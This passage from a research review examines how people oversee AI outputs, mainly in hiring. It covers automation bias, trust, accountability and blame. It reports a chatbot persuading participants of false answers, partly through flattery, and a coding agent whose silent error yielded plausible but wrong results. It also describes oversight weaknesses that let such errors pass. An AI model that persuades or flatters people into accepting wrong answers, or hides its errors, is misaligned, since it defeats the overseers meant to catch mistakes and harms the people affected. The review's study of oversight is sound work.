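The chatbot's record affected how often it persuaded participants only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the chatbot that had always been right and 48 percent for the one that had always been wrong, which the researchers treat as roughly equal. Participants without feedback had not become more careful after four conversations in which the chatbot argued for false answers.

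Participants' trust in the chatbot tended to be high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. This is a serious problem for oversight of hiring, because a suitable applicant whom the company rejects never gets the chance to prove the score wrong. Managers learn about unsuitable applicants who received high scores, since those people come to the interview, but they may work with the system for years without feedback on the most important errors, the rejections of suitable applicants.

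Conversations persuaded people more than a bare statement that the chatbot recommended a particular answer. In the fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded participants 83 percent of the time, and human advisers 65 percent of the time. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion. Overseers who can question an AI about its output may therefore become more confident in a wrong answer, although they might also use the conversation to uncover a mistake.

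### Need for cognition

The participants who best resisted persuasion scored high on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. This fits the idea that such people check an AI's arguments instead of accepting them. But someone who resists right and wrong arguments equally relies on the AI too little instead of too much.

Other results fit this idea less well. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people decided on loan applications or screened job applicants. The AI gave a recommendation and a confidence level. Some participants also saw a local explanation, which shows how features of that application influenced the recommendation. Others saw a description of the model's general rules.

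When the AI was wrong and had stated low confidence, local explanations were associated with less copying of the wrong recommendation among people low in need for cognition, but more copying among people high in it. People who like to think things through may study the listed features until they find a convincing reason for the recommendation. For example, a hiring manager like this might read that an applicant's short time in their last job lowered the score, think of reasons why short stays are a bad sign, and overlook how uncertain the AI was.

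The evidence for this reversal is weak because it comes from only 133 decisions and its p-value of 0.041 is close to the threshold. The published percentages are also hard to reconcile with the statistical model. According to the text, people copied the wrong recommendation 11 to 28 percent of the time, but the model's coefficients for the hiring task correspond to rates of about 60 to 80 percent. Both sets of figures show the same reversal, so its direction may be right, but its size is unknown.

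Taken separately, the two original experiments showed no clear advantage for people high in need for cognition, which did not predict accuracy in one or reduce over-reliance in the other. Cau and Spano also cite research suggesting that such people benefit more when the interface makes them think, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Need for cognition may therefore help in a debate with a chatbot but do harm when the AI gives a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. An employer who selected for it would not know in advance which of these situations the job would resemble.

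### Teachers and unfair marks

Students and online volunteers have no professional experience with most of these tasks. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 teachers from schools across Greece, who judge others' work as part of their job and had 20 years of experience on average. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with five answers and a list showing whether each was correct. Somebody had supposedly already given the work 5 out of 10. The teacher then entered the grade they thought it deserved.

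The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI grading system had given the mark of 5. They also randomly varied the student's answers. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was unduly harsh. Others saw only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was unduly lenient. The outcome was the fairness gap, the distance between the teacher's grade and the deserved grade. Leaving the mark at 5 would give a gap of 3, and correcting it fully would give a gap of zero.

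| Mark of 5 out of 10 | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: the work deserved 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: the work deserved 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | -0.11 (-0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it left a 22 percent larger gap. This headline figure is based on a difference of 0.30, adjusted for the teachers' subject, county and background. Without the adjustment, the average gap was larger by only 0.20, or 14 percent.

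The label made no significant difference when the mark was lenient. This result is uncertain on its own, because its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks, so the contrast is probably real.

When the AI gives a suitable applicant a low score, the error is equivalent to a harsh mark. If hiring managers respond as the teachers did, they will correct fewer of these errors than if a colleague had made them. Much of the harm would fall on applicants with garbled transcripts.

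However, the label accounts for only a small part of the remaining error. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark, they corrected on average only about half of the three points if it was harsh and about a third if it was lenient. Goulas and colleagues think that teachers anchored on the suggested mark, starting from 5 and not moving far enough. This is plausible, but no group graded the work without a suggested mark. Some teachers might have departed from the deserved grade anyway, for example to reward effort.

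The list of correct answers made the right grade easy to work out, so the teachers' difficulty was not mainly in spotting the error. They could see that four of the five answers were correct and still leave the grade too low. Teachers don't usually have such a list when marking, and they are often tired or short of time. Goulas and colleagues note that these conditions could make people rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement. The experiment also asked for only one grade, which had no consequences for a real student.

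### Why a harsh mark from an AI might stand

After grading, the teachers rated whoever had given the mark on ability, responsibility, fairness, intentions and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. The researchers estimated that perceived ability accounted for about 73 percent of the label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because the two perceptions overlap. The proposed explanation is that a strict grader seems to know the subject, and people expect an AI to apply a standard strictly.

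The experiment establishes that the AI label changed the grades teachers chose, but it doesn't establish why. The paper's explanation is that the label raised the grader's perceived ability, which contradicts its own report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader. They did so whether the mark was harsh or lenient, though by a smaller margin when it was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have rated the grader in a way that justified their choice.

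Teachers as a group changed harsh marks less when the marks came from an AI, even though they were sceptical of AI grading. On a scale from -5 to 5, their willingness to let AI grade averaged -1.0, and their view of whether this was ethical averaged -1.3. Among teachers who expressed reservations in written comments, three out of four raised moral concerns, such as whether an AI could take account of a student's illness or family situation. An employer who relied on sceptical answers in an interview could therefore easily appoint someone who defers in practice.

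### Age, education and familiarity with AI

Goulas and colleagues also compared groups of teachers. For harsh marks, the AI label increased the gap among teachers younger than 51 (by 0.46 points), those with a master's or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49). The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. The effect was 0.39 points for men and 0.26 for women, a difference that chance could explain. Years of teaching experience made no clear difference.

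A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. The researchers advise caution because some margins of error overlap, including those for age. They also divided the teachers in many ways, so some striking contrasts are likely to occur by chance. Younger teachers may also have more education and more confidence with technology, so the four results may partly reflect the same people.

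These findings concern demographics, subject and familiarity with technology. The experiment did not measure personality traits or control beliefs, so it does not show whether conscientious teachers or those with an internal locus of control would have corrected the marks more fully. The difference between the age groups, even if real, averages a fraction of a grade point, which is too small to justify preferring older applicants for an oversight post.

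The result for technological literacy challenges the assumption that people who are comfortable with technology make safer overseers. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied experience with AI more directly by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its help. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge.

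This curve could explain the Greek result. A teacher who uses a chatbot every week to prepare lessons may be confident with technology but know little about how an AI grader fails, which would put them near the point on the curve where automation bias is strongest. But the two experiments used different tasks and measured different things, since the teachers rated their own technological literacy and weren't tested on what they knew about AI. An employer can learn less from how often a candidate uses AI than from whether they can describe a mistake it makes.

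Deference depends on knowledge of the task as well as knowledge of AI. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely too much on AI advice, especially as the task becomes harder. A manager who has recruited accountants for ten years may defer much more when screening software engineers. A single deference score for that manager would then be wrong for at least one of the two jobs.

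### How large are the trait effects?

The experiments' results are in different units, so the figures below are rough conversions to correlations for comparison. They show the size of each effect but not its direction.

| What differed | What people did | Result | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locus of control (Sharan and Romano) | Matched random suggestions | About a quarter of a suggestion fewer in ten per standard deviation; not significant | 0.17 |
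| AI or human label, same game | Matched random suggestions | 5.0 or 4.6 out of ten | 0.16 |
| Three decision styles, including buckpassing (Mei and colleagues) | Looked at the AI's verdict | 33% or 25% for strong and weak buckpassers | 0.08 |
| AI or human label (Goulas and colleagues) | Left a harsh mark too low | Gap of 1.58 or 1.38 points | 0.1 |
| AI's stated confidence, high or low (Cau and Spano) | Decided correctly when the AI was right | About 73% or 49% | 0.25 |
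| Chatbot always right or always wrong, with feedback (Jones and colleagues) | Accepted its argument | 67% or 21% | 0.46 |
| The same, without feedback | Accepted its argument | 38% or 48% | 0.1 |

The AI label had about as much influence as the traits did, so not every feature of the situation outweighs personal differences. Information about whether to believe a particular output had a much larger effect. People accepted more of the AI's right answers when it stated high confidence, and they learned to distrust a bad adviser when they saw the correct answers.

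This comparison somewhat favors the situation over traits, because researchers can make a situation as extreme as they like, here with a chatbot that was always wrong, while traits vary only as much as they do among the volunteers. Overseers usually face a subtler difference, such as the one between a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time and one that is right 80 percent of the time. If the experiment had compared those two, the effect would have been far smaller, and five conversations would probably have been too few for anyone to notice the difference.

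High stated confidence helps people when the AI is right, but it may lead them to accept the error when the AI is wrong. The correlation for stated confidence does not show this drawback. An employer can use stated confidence safely only after checking how often highly confident outputs are wrong for the kinds of people the system assesses.

Traits might still matter more in combination with these conditions than alone. Someone who believes that careful review prevents errors may learn faster from feedback, because they take each error as a reason to check the next case differently. A fatalist given the same feedback may conclude that errors are unavoidable. None of these experiments tested this. The one that measured locus of control used random suggestions and random feedback, so players could not learn from either.

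## Who accepts responsibility for safety

An overseer may accept a wrong output because they misjudged it, or because they did not think checking it was up to them. Suppose a survey asks hiring managers whether they agree that "I am responsible for the fairness of our decisions". A manager could agree for four reasons. They may believe their own actions affect how fair the decisions are. They may feel obliged to act when something looks wrong. They may be thinking of their job description, which requires them to review scores. Or they may mean they would accept the blame if an unfair rejection came to light.

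A person can have any one of these without the others:

- **Belief in one's influence.** A manager is sure that replaying recordings prevents unfair rejections. But the company gave that task to a colleague, so the manager feels no need to step in and would blame the colleague for any mistake.
- **Felt obligation.** A manager replays recordings after hours because garbled transcripts trouble them. Nobody assigned them the work, they doubt that it helps, and they would not accept blame for errors they missed.
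- **Assigned duty.** A manager whose contract includes the review approves every score on Friday afternoon without opening a recording. They think that the AI decides anyway, and would say so if anyone complained.
- **Acceptance of blame.** A department head who has never seen the scores apologises to a rejected applicant and takes the blame, although they had no part in the review and no way of influencing it.

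All four might agree with the survey item, but only the second checks anything. Safety locus of control covers only whether people believe they can influence safety, which may partly explain why it predicts self-reported safe behaviour only modestly and injuries hardly at all. An employer can assign a duty quickly, but that does not change what the person believes or feels obliged to do.

### Crediting and blaming the system

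Attribution theory, a branch of social psychology, concerns how people explain outcomes. A recruiter, for example, may attribute a good hire to their own judgement, to the AI's score or to luck. People tend to credit themselves for successes and blame something else for failures, which can include an AI system they used. Psychologists call this self-serving bias.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) point out in *Intelligence brings responsibility* that people hold AI responsible for traffic accidents, even when it only advises a human driver, although nobody holds a car responsible. Their participants saw AI assistants as tools but still gave them a share of the responsibility, with more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones. In the three studies of *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, people who saw a humanlike mind in an AI blamed it more for moral wrongs.

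People can blame an AI for a failure without blaming the humans involved any less. Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, asked students to rate how responsible the operators, the developers and the AI were for failures of automation. The ratings added up to more than 100 percent. A manager who says the AI was largely at fault may feel just as much at fault, so an employer should ask separately about the AI's responsibility and the manager's own.

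Self-interest has a clearer effect. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) found that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own wrongs but not for other people's. This matters when someone delegates a dishonest act to a machine. Suppose a manager wants to avoid hiring parents of young children but cannot do so openly. They tell the AI to favour applicants who are "fully flexible" and leave it to work out what predicts flexibility. The AI gives parents low scores, and the manager can say they never asked for that. If Dong and Bocian's finding applies here, the manager would probably see the AI as partly responsible, but would not excuse a colleague who had done the same.

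The difference here depends on whose wrong it is, not on what kind of person is judging. When an interviewer asks who was to blame for a past failure, the candidate's answer may therefore depend mainly on whether they were involved in it.

### The belief that the AI decides the outcome

*A Mythic Belief Regarding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, Cho and Woo, 2024) introduced the idea of an AI locus of control, a person's belief about how much the AI determines how well their decisions turn out. In Levenson's terms, the AI is a powerful other. This belief differs from trust, because a manager may think that the AI's scores decide who gets hired and also that the scores are poor.

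The researchers built a website on which participants rated the creditworthiness of companies with help from an AI over several sessions. The researchers recorded each decision, and measured performance and attitudes in every session. With panel data like these, which follow the same people over time, researchers can see whether a change in someone's belief goes with a change in their behaviour, whereas a single survey can only compare different people.

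Trust in the AI and the belief that it determined performance developed in parallel, although they differed over time. Only the belief influenced how much participants used the AI, which is surprising because many accounts of reliance assume that trust leads to use. Lee and colleagues suggest that participants showed self-serving bias and coped with the task by disengaging from it. A participant who believes the AI determines the result can follow the AI and blame it for a bad rating.

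The 2024 study's result may not require a self-serving bias. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, by Lee, Cho and colleagues, reports six further credit-rating studies, each with three sessions, in which the AI outperformed its users. As users gained experience, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's advice. If the AI in the 2024 study was also better than its users, those who came to believe that it determined their performance may have noticed that following it improved their results, which would be a good reason to use it more.

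People who use the AI more are not necessarily relying on it too much. The belief changed during the study, so it seems to be less a stable trait than something people learn about a particular system. If an employer measured it in applicants who had never used the company's AI, their answers would mostly be guesses.

### Handing responsibility to an automated aid

The sense of agency is the experience of causing something through one's own action. It is narrower than locus of control, because it concerns what a person feels while acting and can change from one minute to the next. A manager who writes a rejection letter will probably have a stronger sense of having rejected someone than one who clicks "approve all" on a list of 40 rejections.

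Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that computer interfaces can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between users and the harm their decisions cause. She thinks a weaker sense of moral agency could erode accountability, and that the problem gets worse when users regard the interface as a legitimate authority. She writes mainly about military systems, but an "approve all" button has some of the same features. Cummings identifies a risk but does not measure its size.

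*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that gives some idea of what happens when people feel that an aid has taken over. In it, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, such as tracking a target and pressing a button when a gauge entered a red zone. About half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

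Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 among students without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although a look at the gauges or the map would have exposed each one. Overall, though, they did better than students without the aid, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events compared with 84.

Afterwards, the students with the aid rated statements such as "The AMA [automated monitoring aid] allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events". Students who agreed more strongly tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44) and follow more wrong instructions (0.66). The second correlation is far higher than those for locus of control or the Big Five in earlier experiments. Even with only 39 students, its margin of error, from about 0.43 to 0.81, stays well above zero.

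But the statements measured attitudes to this particular aid, not a trait, and the students answered them after the task. Those who had followed the aid without checking may therefore have concluded that they had left the responsibility to it. The belief that the aid made responses more accurate correlated similarly with following wrong instructions (0.59), so both answers may partly reflect a high opinion of the aid. Measuring the attitude before the task, or with several different aids, would show whether some people generally hand over responsibility more readily.

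Other people can take over responsibility in the same way. Skitka reviews research on social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when working in a group. In a 1989 experiment, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A second reviewer may therefore add less safety than an employer expects. If the second reviewer can see the first one's decision, each may rely on the other to have listened to the recording. Asking them to decide separately removes the temptation to rely on a decision they can see, but each may still put in less effort because they know there is another reviewer.

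### Which kinds of accountability reduce errors

Accountability means that a person expects to answer to someone for what they did. Unlike a trait, it is a feature of the situation, so researchers can assign it at random. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and their colleagues tested whether accountability reduces automation bias.

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. It matters what people are accountable for. A hiring manager has a reason to approve scores quickly if they must explain how many applicants they processed this week, but a reason to play the recording if they must explain why they rejected a particular applicant.

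In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. But when the researchers looked at the data again, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

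One possible reason is that pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions add little. Students in a laboratory start with almost no accountability, so instructions can make more difference to them. Experienced overseers may resemble the pilots, in which case adding a line about accountability to their contracts would change little.

The pilots' own feeling of accountability is the closest these experiments come to a personal difference in responsibility. However, the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance or assign the feeling at random. Careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, and a pilot may feel more accountable because he or she has just caught several errors. It is reasonable to ask candidates how they see their responsibility, but not to assume that persuading them to give a better answer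 would make them check more.

Later experiments with small samples also found benefits. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and the half who expected to justify their strategy shared more. Sharing resources is different from checking an AI's output, so this result is weak evidence about whether an accountable overseer would catch a wrong score.

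Accountability can also push people towards the wrong decision. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who must answer to others may choose what they expect those others to prefer. If a manager's boss bought the scoring system and is proud of it, following the score is the safest choice for the manager's standing. If the boss distrusts AI, the safest choice may be a needless override. If the boss asks for reasons without revealing a preference, the manager has less basis for guessing what the boss wants.

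In a thesis, Wilkins points out that most research on accountability concerns dealings between people, and that it is unclear whether the findings apply to today's automation. An accountable person can check a gauge reading in a second. It is much harder to establish whether an applicant's answer deserves 40 or 70 percent, so an accountable manager might listen to the whole recording and still misjudge the score.

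### Blame without control

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from a misleading reading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Clogged filters had been causing trouble for weeks, but the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Newspapers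 blamed human error in their headlines, meaning the operators' error and not the managers' or designers'.

Responsibility is less clear-cut for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. Elish acknowledges that the pilots had enough information to recover, but the design made that information very hard to use. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

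Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and its built-in safety features, which would probably have braked in time, were switched off whenever the car drove itself. Press coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had looked down just before the crash and may have been watching a video. If she was, she neglected her duty. But the company had also given her a task that people do badly, which was to watch a car drive itself for hours and then react within seconds.

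These cases show that operators who had limited control can be blamed, but not how often this happens. Elish chose them to illustrate her idea, and she offers a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press and the plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and by the time the public heard of it, investigators had spent months looking for the cause. Operators seem most exposed to blame when an accident becomes news at once and they visibly did something wrong.

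Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, apply the idea to people who supervise AI agents. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents do ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the results looked correct. The scientists discovered the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had produced them.

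Such a review can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that answered one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. To check how the agents did it, a user would have had to read 90 messages containing 7,230 words. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, developers gave users ways to intervene, such as approval requests, but did less to help them know what the agents could do and see what they were doing. Without that information, users may not know when to intervene.

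They conclude that users risk being blamed for failures that others caused, and recommend that organisations assign oversight only with the time, training, authority and expertise it requires. Their fieldwork supports the point about limited control better than the point about blame, because the scientists were testing agents on purpose and nobody held them liable for the flies. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) raises a similar concern about government offices, where an official may be responsible on paper but have too little time to question an output. Spatola adds, from his own research, that people who get direct answers from an AI come to rely on it more and then miss even obvious errors. Officials can therefore lose some control over decisions for which they are still responsible.

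One argument for clear personal responsibility is that it still makes people check more carefully, even when the system is faulty. The student experiments support this, and Elish herself accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since society cannot hold a machine accountable in the same way. If nobody at a company is responsible for unfair rejections, it will probably make more of them.

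But the students in these simulations could check the automation. In Skitka's version, every gauge was accurate and in plain view, and pressing the right button always worked. Accountability gave the students a reason to check, which they were already able to do. The operators at Three Mile Island already had every reason to prevent a meltdown, but they didn't know the water level, and more accountability would not have changed that. Personal responsibility is therefore worth strengthening where overseers have the information and authority to act on it, since otherwise it mostly determines who gets blamed.

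### When an external belief is accurate

If a hiring manager agrees that "most unfair rejections will happen whatever I do", the answer counts as an external belief on a questionnaire. Whether it is also a sign of fatalism, as an employer might assume, depends on the manager's job.

Suppose the AI gives low scores to 300 applicants a month, 20 of whom are suitable. The manager has time to replay 40 of these recordings, chosen at random, and would recognise 80 percent of the unfair scores among them, or about two. If the company acts on only half of overrides, the manager prevents about one of the 20 unfair rejections each month. The statement is therefore true, and a manager with a strongly internal belief would be wrong about how much control their job gives them.

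If the company gave the manager time to review 150 recordings and acted on every override, the same manager, with no more skill, would prevent eight of the 20. "Most" would still be accurate, but the claim that review makes no difference would be wrong. A manager who kept making that claim would be basing it on something other than the facts of the job.

Better information can have the same effect as more time. In the laboratory Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to classify the leg movements of walking flies. The lead researcher drew a simple graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they did not, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong. The graph could miss errors such as a shift of a single video frame, but it gave him real influence over a process he could not have followed line by line.

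An employer can compare people who do the same job to tell whether a manager's belief reflects a personal trait or the job itself. If nine out of ten managers say that their overrides change nothing, they are most likely right, and the company should be able to check this in its records. A personal tendency becomes more plausible if only one manager says it while colleagues with the same workload and authority regularly get unfair scores corrected.

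Even then, an external belief may be left over from an earlier job. A manager who spent five years in an office where nobody acted on overrides had good reason to stop expecting them to work, and may need to see several of their own corrections take effect before changing their mind. Until that happens, a questionnaire cannot distinguish this manager from someone who believes that their actions make little difference in any job.

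## Whether hazardous-work findings apply to AI oversight

Most of the evidence that control beliefs affect safety comes from nurses, miners, factory workers and others who could get hurt themselves. No published study appears to have measured safety locus of control in people who oversee AI, although researchers may have used versions of the scale for pilots or drivers in little-known work on automation. An employer who wants to apply the findings to an AI review post therefore has to judge how similar the two kinds of work are.

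### Four conditions for carrying a finding over

A finding about a trait applies to a new job if researchers measure the same trait in both jobs, the behaviour matches, the mechanism still works, and the effect is still large enough to matter.

Scales of control beliefs can measure different traits despite having similar names. In their card-game study, Sharan and Romano used the Internal Control Index, a general scale of 28 statements, while the nurses' scale covers only accidents and injuries. General and safety-specific beliefs correlate only moderately, so a result on one scale may not hold for the other.

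Behaviour is harder to match because the same word can cover different actions. *How Can I Trust You?* points out that what counts as reliance depends on how people use the system. In a car that can steer, brake and monitor the road by itself, drivers rely on the automation by leaving it on and watching the road less, while a hiring manager relies on an AI by leaving its score unchanged.

People asked to oversee an AI may also do a different task instead. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most started by grading every test themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. Later they proposed concentrating on the tests where they expected the AI to do worst, such as those with zero marks, full marks or unusual answers, and on cases where too few points made a student fail. A very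 conscientious person might keep regrading every test for longest. This would catch the most errors in a batch of ten, but with a thousand tests the person would run out of time before reaching a student the AI had wrongly failed.

The mechanism matters because a trait can predict performance for a reason that is absent from the new job. Brady and colleagues give the example of a trait that helps only because it reduces stress during multitasking, so it matters less in a job with little multitasking. The presumed mechanism for safety locus of control is that people who believe care prevents harm take more care. This requires a job where care does prevent harm and people can find out that it does.

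Even if these three conditions hold, the correlation may be weaker among AI overseers. Suppose an employer recruits only experienced professionals, whose control beliefs vary 70 percent as much as the nurses' did. This narrower range would reduce the nurses' correlation between control beliefs and safety performance from 0.23 to about 0.16. The link between control beliefs and safe behaviour also varies widely across hazardous workplaces, so nobody can predict from these findings how strong it would be in an office.

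### A ward and a review post compared

The table applies these conditions to the hiring manager who reviews an AI's scores.

| | Factory or ward | AI review post in hiring | Consequence for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets hurt | Often the worker; on a ward, patients too | The applicants | Weakens it, because overseers do not protect themselves by checking |
| How soon errors become visible | A needlestick at once, a back injury perhaps after years | An unsuitable hire within months, a wrongful rejection perhaps never | Weakens it, because overseers seldom see that checking worked |
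| How much the person can control | Their own conduct, but not staffing or equipment | Single scores, if they have time and the company acts on overrides | Depends on the post |
| How reliable warnings are | Variable; many bedside alarms are false | Variable, and most wrong scores trigger no alert | Possible for responses to alerts, doubtful for silent failures |
| What following procedure means | Usually doing the safe thing | Doubting a score enough to check it, then often accepting it | Could reverse the link with following instructions |

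The second row may weaken the mechanism most. A worker who nearly loses a finger in a machine gets a vivid reminder to be careful. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested whether failures have a similar effect on people supervising an AI agent, whose work sometimes contained defects with no outward sign. People resolved 12 of 24 such defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that the extra care can fade after a single uneventful task. People who missed a defect often felt very confident, and seeing the previous round's outcomes did not correct this.

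### The case for transfer

Safety locus of control is a belief about how conduct affects harm, which also applies outside factories. Someone who expects care to prevent harm has a reason to make an effort wherever that expectation is roughly true. Three occupations that combine hazardous work with alarms or automation make it more plausible that the finding could apply to people who review AI outputs.

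Aviation is the closest to AI oversight in one important respect, because airline pilots spend much of a flight supervising automated systems and their procedures require them to check those systems. In the Detroit crash, for example, the crew both broke a rule and missed a failure by skipping their checklist. In such work, people who follow safety rules also question the machine, as a good hiring manager should. Sharan and Romano cite earlier research linking an internal locus of control in aviation to independent decisions and good use of information, both useful when reviewing an AI's output.

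Researchers have also expected control beliefs to matter in automated driving. In *A Proposed Psychological Model of Driving Automation*, Stanton and Young name locus of control as one of six main psychological variables, alongside feedback, mental workload, stress, situation awareness and the driver's mental picture of the system. *Scared to Trust?* examines whether related traits, anxiety and negative views of oneself, predict trust in highly automated driving. But the first work is theoretical and the second concerns trust, and the experiments on drivers' control beliefs and reactions were too small to be conclusive.

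Aviation also resembles hiring more closely than driving does. A researcher quoted in Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* says that a pilot sometimes has several minutes to find the cause of a problem and take over, while a driver has seconds. Pilots retrain when their aircraft get new automation, but drivers do not have to. A hiring manager who has until the afternoon to listen to a recording is closer to the pilot. A belief that effort brings results is more likely to influence behaviour when people have time to decide whether to make the effort.

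Nurses protect other people as well as themselves, so the nursing evidence partly answers the objection that overseers are never in danger. *Owning Workplace Safety* also cites a 2009 study that linked safety locus of control to how often people communicate errors. Reporting an error on a ward, much as in an office, requires noticing a problem, telling somebody who can fix it, and accepting that the report may be unwelcome. Control beliefs may also predict voluntary efforts like this better than they predict obedience to rules.

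Experiments also suggest that findings about older automation apply to AI. In *Automated decision aids*, participants judged whether simulated aircraft would come into conflict. Compared with working without an aid, they were more accurate when the aid's advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When they rejected wrong advice and answered correctly, they took longer than on similar cases without an aid. Radiologists and food-quiz volunteers likewise did worse when an AI gave them a wrong answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that research on trust in earlier automation remains relevant to AI. If people make similar mistakes with both kinds of system, the traits that protect them from those mistakes may be similar too.

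### The case against

The researchers who developed the nurses' scale suspect that belief in personal control matters less in jobs with little autonomy. Many AI overseers have little autonomy or information. JOLT Digest argues that laws requiring a human in the loop falsely assume this person can intervene. If overseers in a particular office can't intervene, hiring for belief in personal control would only bring in people who overestimate their influence.

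AI also makes it harder to know how to be careful. A nurse can see whether a bed rail is up, but a hiring manager cannot see whether a score of 62 percent is correct. Even a manager who is fully committed to preventing harm may not know which of the day's 60 scores to check. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers of AI often have to interpret probabilities, which may drift over time, instead of fixed signals. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish traditional automation, which follows fixed rules, from AI, which deals with uncertainty and new situations.

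The wish to avoid personal danger may explain part of the results from hazardous work. In Haas and Yorio's survey of American miners, risk avoidance predicted near misses better than control beliefs did. A manager who approves an AI's low score for an applicant faces no physical danger, so the manager needs some other motive to be careful, such as concern for applicants or fear of a complaint. The miners' answers are weak evidence of how strong that motive would be.

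Even traits that concern automation directly do not always predict how people use AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found no link between propensity to trust and reliance on AI assistance. One possible reason comes from research on trust between people. Li and colleagues explain that a person's general tendency to trust matters early in a relationship, but their judgement of the other party may eventually matter more. The same may be true for an overseer who works with one system every day.

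In an experiment with 52 people doing two tasks at once, Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang did find that dependence on automation was related to decision style, willingness to take risks and agreeableness. With so few participants, the correlations probably overstate the real ones, and none of these traits is locus of control.

A larger objection is that the situation may outweigh any trait. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace over-reliance to technical design and the organisation as well as to the user. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* adds staffing, training and the division of responsibilities. In a three-month study of everyday oversight work, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) treats badly designed work as one way oversight fails. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets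 that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Under such a target, managers who check carefully would miss it, and a correlation with a trait found in a hospital that rewards careful checking could disappear.

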